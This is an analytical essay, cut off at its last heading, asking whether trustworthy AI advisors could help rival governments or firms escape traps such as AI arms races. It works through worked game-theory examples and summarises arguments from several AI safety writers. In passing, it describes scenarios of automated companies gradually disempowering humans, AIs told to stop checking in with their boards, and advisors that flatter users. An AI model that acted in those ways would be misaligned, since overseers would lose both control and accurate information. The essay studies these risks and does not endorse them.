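# Could wise AI advisors get rivals out of traps that none of them wants?

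## Traps, equilibria and what an AI advisor would do

A multipolar trap, or trap, is a situation in which each actor makes the best choice given what the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than they could be if they coordinated. The usual example is an arms race, in which two countries spend heavily on weapons, end up no safer relative to each other, and would both rather have spent the money on something else. Some writers on AI argue that honest and very capable AI advisors would help governments, companies and voters out of traps by showing them where a race leads and suggesting a better alternative. Critics reply that people in a trap often already know where it leads. Judging between these views requires a few concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

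The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a lakeside community whose residents can dump their rubbish in the lake or take it to a less convenient landfill. To use invented numbers, suppose there are ten households, the landfill costs each one that uses it $30 a month in petrol and time, and each household that dumps does $5 of damage a month to every household on the lake, including itself. A household that dumps saves $30 and loses $5 from its own rubbish, so it gains $25 whatever the neighbours do. If all ten households reason this way, each bears $50 of damage a month, which is $20 more than if they had all used the landfill.

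Everyone dumping is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. If one household switched to the landfill by itself, its costs would rise from $50 to $75, because the other nine would keep fouling the water. An equilibrium need not be good, or even tolerable. Everyone using the landfill is a mutually better outcome, meaning one that every party prefers to the present one. The lake is a trap because the households are in an equilibrium even though a mutually better outcome exists.

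### "Meditations on Moloch"

The idea reached a wide readership through *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a long essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on his site Slate Star Codex. Moloch is a god of child sacrifice in the Hebrew Bible, and Allen Ginsberg used the name in his poem *Howl* for something monstrous in modern civilisation. Alexander used it to explain how a system can persist when everyone hates it. On his account, no one keeps the system going. Each person responds sensibly to incentives, and together they produce a result that none of them chose.

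He works through fourteen examples, from arms races and sweatshops to cancer and scientific publishing, and finds much the same pattern. People compete over one thing, and somebody discovers that giving up some other value brings an advantage. Those who give it up prosper, the rest follow or disappear, and everyone ends up about where they started, but without that value. The remedy is obvious to an outside observer, but no one in the trap can carry it out. He thinks four things have kept such traps in check: spare resources, physical limits, competitions that reward pleasing customers or voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three and doubts that coordination will be enough. The lasting solution he sees is a superhuman AI that shares human values and has no rivals left. That AI would govern, whereas AI advisors would leave decisions to the people and institutions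 already in the trap, which is a more modest hope but perhaps a harder one to fulfil.

The essay still influences how people talk about AI. Language Log's *Moloch's Bargain?* traced the name of a 2025 paper, "Moloch's Bargain", to the essay through the paper's bibliography. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply, calls the essay too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are wholly selfish. The reply suggests that niceness can win if people are only 95 per cent selfish. Suppose each household on the lake counts a neighbour's dollar as worth five cents of its own. With nine neighbours, the $45 of damage that its rubbish does to them counts for $2.25, against a saving of $25, so it still dumps. With two hundred neighbours, each suffering the same $5, the damage would count for $50 and it would stop. A little concern for others can therefore get people out of a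 trap in which one act hurts a great many people, but it does much less for two rivals.

The word "multipolar" has a separate origin. The Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world, and refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) makes the idea more concrete with several versions of a story in which automated companies gradually push humans out of the economy. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but the ending is the same because the competitive pressure to produce remains regardless of who takes each step. If he is right, correcting one company or one AI system may leave the process intact.

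### The race game

A small game can represent the larger races. Two actors, A and B, are developing the same powerful technology, and each chooses Slow or Race. Each actor that races adds an independent probability q of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe is 1 − q with one racer and (1 − q)² with two. If both go Slow, each receives 3. A lone racer receives 5 if there is no catastrophe, or 5(1 − q) on average, and the other actor receives 0. If both race, each receives 1 if there is no catastrophe, or (1 − q)² on average.

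| A's choice, B's choice | A receives | B receives | A, if q = 0 | B, if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, Slow | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Race, Slow | 5(1 − q) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Slow, Race | 0 | 5(1 − q) | 0 | 5 |
| Race, Race | (1 − q)² | (1 − q)² | 1 | 1 |

The payoff of zero for falling behind makes losing the race exactly as bad as the catastrophe, so a side that is sure its rival will race has nothing to lose by racing too. Some governments may see it that way. A government that preferred second place to catastrophe would assign falling behind a higher payoff, which would make this a different game.

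When q = 0, the race carries no danger. If B goes Slow, A gets 3 by going Slow and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by going Slow and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and B's position mirrors A's, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does. The name comes from a story about two arrested bank robbers who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general test for the dilemma, in which exploiting a cooperator must have the highest payoff, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. Here those payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

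A can reach this result from its own payoffs alone, without distrusting B or guessing what B is thinking. Mild goodwill doesn't help either. If A valued B's payoff at a twentieth of its own, both going Slow would be worth 3.15 to A, and racing alone would still be worth 5. Taking turns would also be no improvement. If the two sides tossed a coin for the right to race alone, each would expect 2.5, less than the 3 it gets when both go Slow.

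### Three situations that people call traps

People use "trap" for situations that differ in what keeps the actors stuck. The lake example can illustrate all of them with small changes to the costs.

Under the original costs the lake is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race game at q = 0. Suppose instead that one household's rubbish spoils the whole lake, doing $50 of damage to each household, and that further rubbish makes it no worse. If the other nine households use the landfill, the tenth should as well, because dumping would cost it $50 and the trip costs $30. If even one neighbour dumps, the trip is wasted money. This is an assurance game, in which each side does best to cooperate if and only if the other side does. It has two equilibria, everyone at the landfill and everyone dumping, and every household prefers the first.

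The other common name, stag hunt, goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and waiting for a stag alone 0. A hunter who thinks his partner is as likely to leave as to stay expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he takes the hare. He should wait only if he is more than 75 per cent sure that his partner will stay. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because doubts about each member add up. A household on the easily spoiled lake needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that all nine neighbours will use the landfill. If it trusts each of them, separately, at 90 per cent, the chance that all nine comply is only about 39 per cent, so it dumps. No household on that lake wants to cheat, but each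 may dump because it doubts the others or doubts that they trust it.

In the remaining case, the households are mistaken about the payoffs. Suppose the costs are the original ones, except that each household's rubbish drifts back to its own shore and does $40 of damage there, which nobody has noticed. The households believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but each would save money by using the landfill even if all the others kept dumping. Strictly speaking, this isn't a trap, because dumping is nobody's best choice, but it looks exactly like one from outside, and the people in it make the same complaints.

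| Monthly cost to one household | All use the landfill | It alone dumps | It alone uses the landfill | All dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | $30 | $5 | $75 | $50 |
| Assurance game | $30 | $50 | $80 | $50 |
| Mistake about the payoffs (true costs) | $30 | $40 | $75 | $85 |

Alexander's examples include more than one kind of game. A fish farmer who pays for a filter while his competitors pollute the water faces a prisoner's dilemma. The essay also imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses. This is an assurance game, because if all the citizens stopped at once, none of them would have any reason to start again. The race game can also change kind, depending on the size of q.

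People disagree about which kind is more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics object to treating the prisoner's dilemma as a model of cooperation problems at all, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there and so the "problem" would have no solution. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* goes further in its title. "Schelling problems" here are cases with several good equilibria where the parties disagree over which to pick, like two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs. The case for AI advisors may be much stronger in some of these situations than in others, so it matters which one a real race resembles.

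### Advisors, delegates and mediators

An advisor here is an AI system that gives information and recommendations to a principal, the person or body it serves, and leaves the decision to that principal. The argument usually supposes that the advisor is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the principal wants and does not deceive the principal. The first half of this definition comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He used the phrase "intent alignment" for it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021).

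He means it as a statement about motives, so an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned in his sense. An intent-aligned advisor to A in the race game could therefore still misjudge q. It also has no obligation to B, so if A's leaders want above all to win, it will help them win.

Unlike an advisor, which leaves the last step to a human, a delegate takes that step itself. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for users, says a user gives such an agent authority to bind the user, private information and a stake in the outcome. American agency law has long required human agents in that position to be loyal, stay within their authority, keep confidences, and deal candidly and diligently. The more authority an agent has, the higher the stakes. As *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out, when firms let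 AI agents negotiate with suppliers, the agents' offers and concessions directly set the terms of the contract, and a systematic error can spread across every deal they make.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles using the same AI model for each. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips, and each player knew only their own values for the chips. In one game players could call on an Advisor, which recommended a move that they could accept or revise. In another they could call on a Coach, which commented on moves they had drafted, and in a third on a Delegate, which made moves that they could not veto. Players liked the Advisor best, and 44 per cent would have chosen it again, compared with 19 per cent for the Delegate. Yet compared with earlier groups that had no AI, access to the Advisor raised a group's gains by less than one percentage point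 of the possible maximum. Access to the Delegate raised them by about eight points, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons.

The AI gave good advice in the Advisor games, where accepted trades that began with an AI-assisted proposal created more joint value than trades people proposed unaided. But people often changed or ignored the advice, perhaps partly because they had sixty seconds a turn and the AI used more than ten of them. Because a trade happened only when both sides accepted it, the game also lacked the difficulty of a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can agree to a deal and then break it.

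According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, handing a decision to an autonomous agent also seems to work as a commitment, because it stops people from changing course halfway through. An advisor can't provide that commitment, because rivals know the government can still change course until the last moment.

Advisors and delegates each serve one side, while a mediator recommends an action to each player and is trusted by all of them. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (2013) adds the condition that keeps players following the suggestions: no player gains by ignoring its own suggestion if the others follow theirs. "Hunt the stag", said to both hunters, meets this condition. "Go Slow", said to both sides of the race game at q = 0, does not, because either side could get 5 by ignoring it.

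*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) studies a stronger mediator, which acts for the players who let it. Each player names a move and says whether the mediator may replace it. If fewer than two players give permission, all the named moves stand. If two or more do, the mediator looks for moves that give those players the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than their own choices would have. In the race game at q = 0, if both sides named Race and gave permission, the mediator would play Slow for both, and each would get 3 instead of 1. Neither could gain by withdrawing permission, since both would then race. With only two players, giving permission never leaves a player worse off.

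Both sides must let the mediator control their moves, which is a lot to ask of rival governments, and somebody has to design it. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of AI agents in social dilemmas, every agent proposes a mediator whose full plan is public, and the agents then choose one by vote. Rivals who wanted a shared mediator would have to agree on its design before it could help them.

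## The argument and the people who make it

Most of the case for AI advisors appears in forum comments, an interview and a blog post. Some of its proponents worry about a war or an arms race between great powers, while others worry about automated companies escaping human control. They also give different reasons why good advice would change anyone's behavior.

### A few governments that want to survive

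An early version of the argument appeared in 2021 in the comments under Critch's post about automated companies that push humans out of the economy. Critch had argued that organisations interested only in power would overtake those with other values, because their creators would fail to strike a bargain to prevent it. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that such a bargain would need only a few parties, and that they would badly want it. He put the yearly output of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion, China's at more than $14 trillion and the world's at more than $130 trillion. On those figures, the two blocs produce over 40 per cent of the total. Their true share is probably higher, since his world figure seems to adjust for purchasing power while his figure for China does not. AI and computing are even more concentrated. These governments already regulate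 companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

Shulman then supposes that "one-to-one" alignment works, meaning each AI system is aligned with the particular person or body it serves. It only has to work well enough that a government's own AI won't blatantly lie to it about a coming extermination of humanity. The advisors would then tell leaders that conflict, or havens for unregulated AI, would probably kill everyone in every country, including the leaders. They would also help a government detect and suppress any AI company or product trying to overthrow it. Internationally, a handful of powers could force a slowdown on everyone else, and they could give up a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller actors. Shulman thinks their motive would resemble the fear that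 has restrained nuclear powers more than the altruism that climate policy requires.

In the race game, suppose A's leaders believe that racing is safe, and their advisor convinces them that q is really 0.5. Racing alone is now worth 2.5 to A, less than the 3 it gets if both sides go Slow, so A no longer wants to race if B goes Slow. But if B races, A still gets 0.25 by racing and 0 by going Slow. Both sides racing is therefore still an equilibrium, and they need a way to leave it together. Having few parties helps, because each government has to trust only one rival, while a household on the easily spoiled lake had to trust nine neighbours.

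Shulman thought the argument would still hold despite fairly large shifts in the balance of power. It could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the leading powers could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own, at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Shulman gave no number. He conceded that the United States and China "might well wreck the world by knowingly taking gargantuan risks", even with aligned advisors, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He found it hard to imagine corporate boards competing their way to catastrophe without an extreme failure of alignment. His concession about the two countries is a large one, because a government that knowingly takes such a risk has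 already heard the warning, and a more accurate warning wouldn't help much.

Another commenter described a war that nobody chooses, in which leaders hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but bad at bargaining. The systems make hair-trigger threats, sincerely assure their leaders that the threats are wise, and end up fighting to mutual ruin. Shulman doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He thought an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should be reasonably good at forecasting that risk. Bargaining might still fail, but on average the failure shouldn't come as a surprise, because the AI would have given calibrated forecasts, in which events rated at 20 per cent happen about a fifth of the time. He was therefore more confident that advisors would prevent blunders than that they would prevent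 a conflict whose odds both sides understood.

### Letting aligned AI design the cooperation

Critch concluded from his scenarios that researchers should put more effort into bargaining and cooperation between AI systems and less into making each system serve its own user. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in the same thread. She accepted that AI systems serving different users might deal with one another in ways that left all the users worse off, and that better design might prevent it. But she argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to produce the better design, and that an uncooperative AI would have a reason to make itself cooperative if it saw even a small probability that its peers would do the same.

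The race game at q = 0 shows why a small probability could be enough. Suppose A's AI can become a system that goes Slow when it recognises a counterpart built the same way, and races otherwise. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that B's AI has made the same change, and that it will race if it hasn't. If both have changed, A gets 3 instead of 1. If only A's has changed, A still races and gets 1. The change therefore raises A's average payoff from 1 to 1.1, which gives A a reason to make it even without goodwill towards B.

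However, A's new system must reliably tell partners from racers. If it mistakes a racer for a partner, A gets 0 instead of 1, and with these numbers the change stops benefiting A once the system makes that mistake more than about one time in ten. The AI must also control the choice, so Kosoy's point applies better to delegates than to advisors. She presented it only as plausible and called for more research.

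Shulman shared her doubt about specialised research on cooperation between AI systems, since smart, aligned systems could do that work themselves. He added that the more important coordination problems seemed to come earlier, among the humans developing the technology. If he is right, some of the hardest bargaining will happen before the best advisors exist.

Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment appeared earlier, asked Critch why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't explain to its board where things were heading. He argued that an aligned firm should want human help in avoiding an outcome it also regarded as catastrophic. Critch replied that, to keep up with competitors, the boards would already have told their AIs to stop checking in.

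### The COVID-19 example

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman described how advisors might have changed the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, starting before the outbreak. The pandemic did more than $10 trillion of damage, and experts already knew that something like it was likely to come, so he thinks governments should have been spending around $100 billion a year on prevention. That spending would break even if it cut the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 1 percentage point.

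When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials may have tried to keep bad news from their superiors, because a panic could hurt their careers. Shulman imagines leaders in Beijing with an AI that reads the mixed local reports and forecasts how much an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. Local officials would have AI advisors too, and those who followed honest advice could point to it later if anyone tried to blame them.

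In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty test while preventing others from testing. A trusted advisor could have told the president what the delay would do to his chances of re-election, and which objections to overrule. Shulman thinks Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for vaccines in advance, deserved at least ten times the money. He estimates that European governments lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved by haggling over vaccine prices. Advisors could also have explained how to start challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, and warned of the offices where approval would stall.

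He gives a reason to think politicians would act on all this. A politician who pays early for a vaccine risks embarrassment if it fails, and gets less credit for success than blame for failure. If everyone knew what a reliable system, which he calls "HonestGPT", recommended, following the recommendation would give the politician cover, and ignoring it would look much worse if things went wrong. Public advice would therefore change the politician's incentives as well as inform him.

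The example is persuasive about mistakes and bad incentives inside a government, but it offers less support for the claim that advisors could end a race between governments. A country that tests early or buys enough vaccine benefits whatever its rivals do, so most of these failures resemble the lake whose households misjudge the harm done by their own rubbish. Shulman also tells the story knowing how it ended. A real advisor in January 2020 would have had to offer probabilities, and officials would have had to act on them while the outbreak still looked small.

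The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a case closer to a real contest. During an election campaign, an opposition party might gain from a slower vaccine, and it could ask its own advisors how to delay one. Shulman answered that such sabotage works only if voters blame the wrong people. If even 5 per cent of voters took an honest AI's account seriously and voted on it, he said, the political effect could be enormous. The advice works here by informing a third party, the voters, who can punish the saboteur, but two rival superpowers have no common electorate to do that.

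Shulman expects people of every party, country and religion to be able to train AI systems for accurate prediction, look inside them to see what they treat as true, and get the same answers. That agreement would itself be evidence, as it is when scientists of different religions agree on the age of the dinosaurs. He says the parties' ability to verify an AI's honesty could be a "critical linchpin". He also worries that people will choose AI systems that protect their beliefs, and that governments will impose such systems on their populations. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and thinks much better is more likely.

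Shulman's views on pausing AI development are consistent with this. According to 80,000 Hours, he does not support AI companies pausing voluntarily, but sees a stronger case for binding international controls closer to the critical period. He expects more political will once there is clear evidence of what AI can do, and fears that those who pause early will be unable to pause again when it matters more. In the race game, an actor that goes Slow alone gets 0, so an advisor that simply recommended restraint would give its principal bad advice.

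### Self-interest without coordination

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a narrower argument in 2025 in comments on the paper "Gradual Disempowerment". The paper argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Once machines can do the same jobs better, that need weakens, and competition pushes every institution to rely on humans less.

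Greenblatt answered that people would ask where this was going. If wise AI systems, each aligned with a particular person, predicted that some way of running a company or a state would leave all humans powerless, the people in charge would choose another. He could imagine some leaders deceiving the public, or keeping good advisors from it, to take power. He did not believe that very powerful people would let their own organisations deceive them without ever asking for advice. Shareholders could also vote against a course that would leave them dead or powerless. If a few organisations went astray anyway, others, warned by their own advisors, could take them to court.

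He stresses that this "isn't about coordination". He expects people to keep power because each of them wants it. He illustrates this with two AI companies. The people at A don't care whether humans stay in control, and the people at B do. B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and the winner takes everything. If alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as A's does while still answering to humans, and keeping humans alive takes very few resources. B then wins almost half the time.

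Suppose alignment isn't solved and B must spend an extra month on safety to get a 50 per cent chance of success. B then wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. Half of those wins turn out well, so B's chance of such a win falls to one in six. That is serious, but Greenblatt sees it as a one-time loss. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, expects competition to keep disadvantaging any group that insists on human control.

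Greenblatt also limits his claim in ways that matter for traps. He notes in passing that problems that require coordination "might not be like this". He also admits that an equilibrium in which everyone seeks power and loses it is possible in principle, though he sees no very plausible case for one. His confidence is only about the complete loss of human power. Even without misaligned AI, he finds it quite plausible that conflict during a period of explosive AI progress would kill more than half of humanity.

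An advisor that served only A's interests in the race game at q = 0 would correctly tell A to race. Greenblatt's argument is a reason to expect advisors to protect people from arrangements that are bad for them individually, but not to expect A and B to stop racing.

### Shared reasoning

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber relies on the coordination that Greenblatt sets aside. He considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. He assumes that people trust their AI advisors, and that the advisors deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth. He also assumes "shared epistemics", meaning enough common ground for different advisors and the people they serve to trust one another's reasoning. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, he argues, the advisors will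 say so and humanity will be able to coordinate around their advice.

Goldhaber offers two scenarios. In the one about the public, everyone in the world has a trustworthy advisor, and many people learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion. The advisors also work out that other people, with equally good advisors, will reach similar conclusions. This produces common knowledge, where everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A preference cascade follows, in which people act on a view once they see how many others hold it. He thinks the result would carry more force than a poll or a petition, and would halt the race.

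That might be enough on the easily spoiled lake, where doubt about the neighbours is the only obstacle. On the original lake, each household would still gain by dumping, even after everyone had agreed that dumping was terrible. Voters, unlike the households, can demand a law. But even if a large majority in every country demanded a halt, each government would still want to know that the others had really stopped.

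The scenario about governments deals with that problem more directly. Goldhaber describes a standoff called Mutually Assured Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each state has reason to sabotage its rivals' AI projects before one of them gains a decisive advantage. A misunderstanding could be disastrous. Advisors would make sure that every government understood the standoff and the consequences of its actions, and knew that the others were considering similar advice. They would also recommend hardware and institutions for verifying that parties keep their agreements. Goldhaber says that shared access to excellent strategic advice "turns an adversarial game into a cooperation game".

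That seems too strong. If A and B both had perfect advice at q = 0, both would learn that they do better by racing, and sharing that lesson wouldn't change it. Verification might, if breaking a promise to go Slow brought a penalty large enough to cancel the gain. The argument therefore depends more on the recommendation about hardware and institutions than on the shared understanding.

Goldhaber doesn't predict that either scenario will happen. He opposes building advisors to promote a particular policy, because people would stop trusting them. His reasons for doubt are that advisors may flatter their users, that AI companies may bias them against warnings about catastrophe, and that developers may find it quicker to build smarter systems than trustworthy ones.

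His account and Greenblatt's would therefore lead to different priorities. On Greenblatt's view, a good advisor helps protect a shareholder even if nobody else has one. On Goldhaber's, an advisor becomes more useful as more people have one and trust each other's, so a brilliant system trusted by only one government would do little to end a race.

### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but together their claims form six premises, each of which faces an objection.

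1. **The advisor sees the trap.** It can tell where the race leads and how large the danger is. Unprecedented catastrophes leave few past cases to learn from, so even a very capable system might not be able to pin down q.
2. **The principal believes the advisor.** A leader who can't check the reasoning may be unable to tell an honest advisor from a flattering or biased one.
3. **The advisor finds a mutually better outcome.** There may be several, and each rival's advisor will push for the one that favours its own side.
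4. **The advice creates shared expectations.** Advice that A receives in private tells B nothing about what A now believes or intends to do.
5. **The advisor makes agreement stick.** In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by breaking the agreement, however well it understands the consequences.
6. **The principal follows the advice.** Competition may punish anyone who stops to consult, as Critch and Krueger argue, and leaders may be less free to act than they appear, as Jan Kulveit, another author of the disempowerment paper, argues.

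If the premises were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be about 53 per cent. They probably aren't independent, since an advisor that can forecast a race accurately is also more likely to find a good way out of it. Some situations also need fewer premises. If A is mistaken about what is good for it, A has to hear the truth, believe it and act on it, whatever B believes. Greenblatt's argument and most of the COVID-19 example need little more than this. An assurance game also requires an outcome that both sides can aim for and a shared expectation that both will choose it, which is where Goldhaber's common knowledge would help most.

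Getting out of a prisoner's dilemma takes all six, including an agreement that holds when either side could gain by breaking it. Among these writers' proposals, Kosoy's self-modifying AIs and Goldhaber's verification hardware are the most direct ways to get such an agreement, and neither is advice in the ordinary sense. In both, the advisor would mainly help build something that changes what the rivals can safely promise.

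## Whether an advisor could see the danger and be believed

In the race game, an accurate estimate of q can change what the two sides want to do. A side that races alone gets 5(1 − q), and each side gets 3 if both go Slow. These payoffs are equal when q is 0.4. Below that, racing alone is worth more, so the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, a side that expects its rival to go Slow does better by going Slow too, so they are in an assurance game.

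| q | Each side's payoff if both go Slow | Payoff from racing alone | Each side's payoff if both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 0.64 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 0.36 | On the boundary |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 | Assurance game |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | Assurance game |

Even with the forecast, both sides racing remains an equilibrium whenever q is below 1, as in the earlier example with q at 0.5. At q = 0.7, a joint race leaves only a 9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, yet neither side gains by stopping alone. A true forecast can show the sides a way out, but whether they take it depends on how confident each is that the other will too.

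The bad equilibrium survives because losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe in this game. Suppose instead that both sides value a catastrophe at −2 and falling behind at 0, and that q is 0.5. If B races and A goes Slow, A faces a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its average payoff is −1. If A races too, that chance rises to 75 per cent and A's average payoff falls to −1.25. A should now go Slow even if B races, and it has a stronger reason to do so if B goes Slow. The same reasoning applies to B, so neither side needs to trust the other.

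*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression in a model of two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work. When the states see little harm in losing control of the technology, they race. When they see more harm, each will pause if the other does, and when they see greater harm still, each will pause regardless. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is so dangerous that the real race already depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is still small but growing, as more people come to fear a loss of control. An advisor could narrow that disagreement by estimating the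 danger. It could help less in judging how bad it would be to come second to a rival superpower, because that depends partly on what a government values.

The forecast also has to be about the right risk. In the race game, that is q, the risk that each racer adds. If both sides faced a further 50 per cent risk of catastrophe whatever they did, every payoff would halve, and q would still have to reach 0.4 before restraint made sense. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms advancing a dangerous technology. When stopping does not end the danger, a higher level of risk throughout even makes the race last longer, because firms with little future to protect lose little by continuing. Only the growth of the risk as the technology advances restrains them. An advisor that reported only that the situation was already dire might therefore encourage its principal to carry on.

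People may also respond to their position in a race rather than to the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave participants a repeated choice between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more in every round, whatever the other player did, but it added to a player's own risk of disaster. When the maximum risk was above about 13 per cent, two players who always chose safety would have earned more in total than two who never did. Yet the participants' unsafe choices followed their position in the race rather than the level of risk. A leader whose side is behind may do the same, even with an excellent estimate of q.

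### When the truth leaves both sides worse off

Suppose that nobody knows q, and both sides think it equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.7. Racing alone is then worth 2.75 on average, less than the 3 each side gets if both go Slow, so both going Slow is an equilibrium. Now suppose that trusted advisors tell both sides the true value before they choose. If it is 0.7, they can still go Slow and get 3 each. If it is 0.2, racing alone is worth 4, so both race and each gets 0.64. The average payoff falls from 3 to 1.82, so each side would give up as much as 1.18 to keep both from learning q.

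The same news would help two sides that had been complacent. If they had seen only a 30 per cent chance that q was 0.7, their average estimate of q would have been 0.35, and they would have raced, for an average payoff of about 0.48. Once they knew the true value of q, they could stop in the 30 per cent of cases where racing is very dangerous, and the average payoff would rise to about 1.35. Accurate forecasts therefore help rivals who underrate the danger, but can hurt rivals who are holding back only because they are unsure.

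Keeping everyone ignorant would be hard, because each side would like to learn q in secret. Suppose the odds are even again, but only A has an advisor. When q is 0.7, both sides go Slow and get 3. When q is 0.2, A races alone and gets 4 while B gets 0. A averages 3.5 and B 1.5. Even if B knows that A has an advisor, it still does best by going Slow, because racing would average only 1.07.

| Who learns q | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
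|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| B only | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Both sides | 1.82 | 1.82 |

The decision to consult an advisor is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better with an advisor whether or not the other has one, but if both have one, both end up worse off than if neither did.

Information can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to the group as a whole. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, illustrated this with a community whose members all own the same claims to corn. Each has 100 units now and will have either 200 or 80 next year. A member who secretly learns which it will be can profit by selling neighbours the claims that pay out only in the other case. If everyone learns it at once, prices adjust and each person ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, so the community should pay nothing for the news.

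Public news can do harm when people's holdings differ. Suppose half the farmers in a valley have land that does well in wet years and the other half have land that does well in dry ones. Before the season, they can agree to share their harvests so that nobody is ruined. If a reliable forecast arrives first, the farmers who expect a good harvest have no reason to share. Hirshleifer showed that people who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

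The farmers lose their insurance and the two racers lose the doubt that kept them from being tempted to race, but in both cases the harm depends on when the information arrives. The forecast does no damage if it comes after the farmers have traded. If A and B could bind themselves to go Slow before their advisors reported, they could safely learn that q was 0.2. Hirshleifer also found that public information has value when people can still change what they produce. A warning that identified a dangerous design in time to fix it could lower q itself. If the sides were going to race anyway, cutting q from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise each one's payoff from 0.25 to 0.64.

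Advisors would also estimate how far along the rival is, and knowing that is a separate danger. Shulman helped to show this eight years before he argued for AI advisors in the comments under Critch's post. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can skimp on safety to finish sooner. They were surprised to find that information increases the risk of disaster. A leading team that knows exactly how close the second team is will take whatever risk it needs to stay ahead, which can be a large risk if the two are close.

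Later work found that such knowledge can also help. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled states that trade safety against speed while developing a dangerous military technology, and varied what the states know about one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which compares the same cases of unknown, private and public information, finds that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover they are close. Roussel and colleagues find something similar for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Near-certainty makes a leader confident and a laggard desperate, while moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in a wider range of cases. Whether better advisors would calm a race therefore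 depends largely on what they find, and on whether the sides have already made promises they can't easily break.

### How well AI systems forecast now

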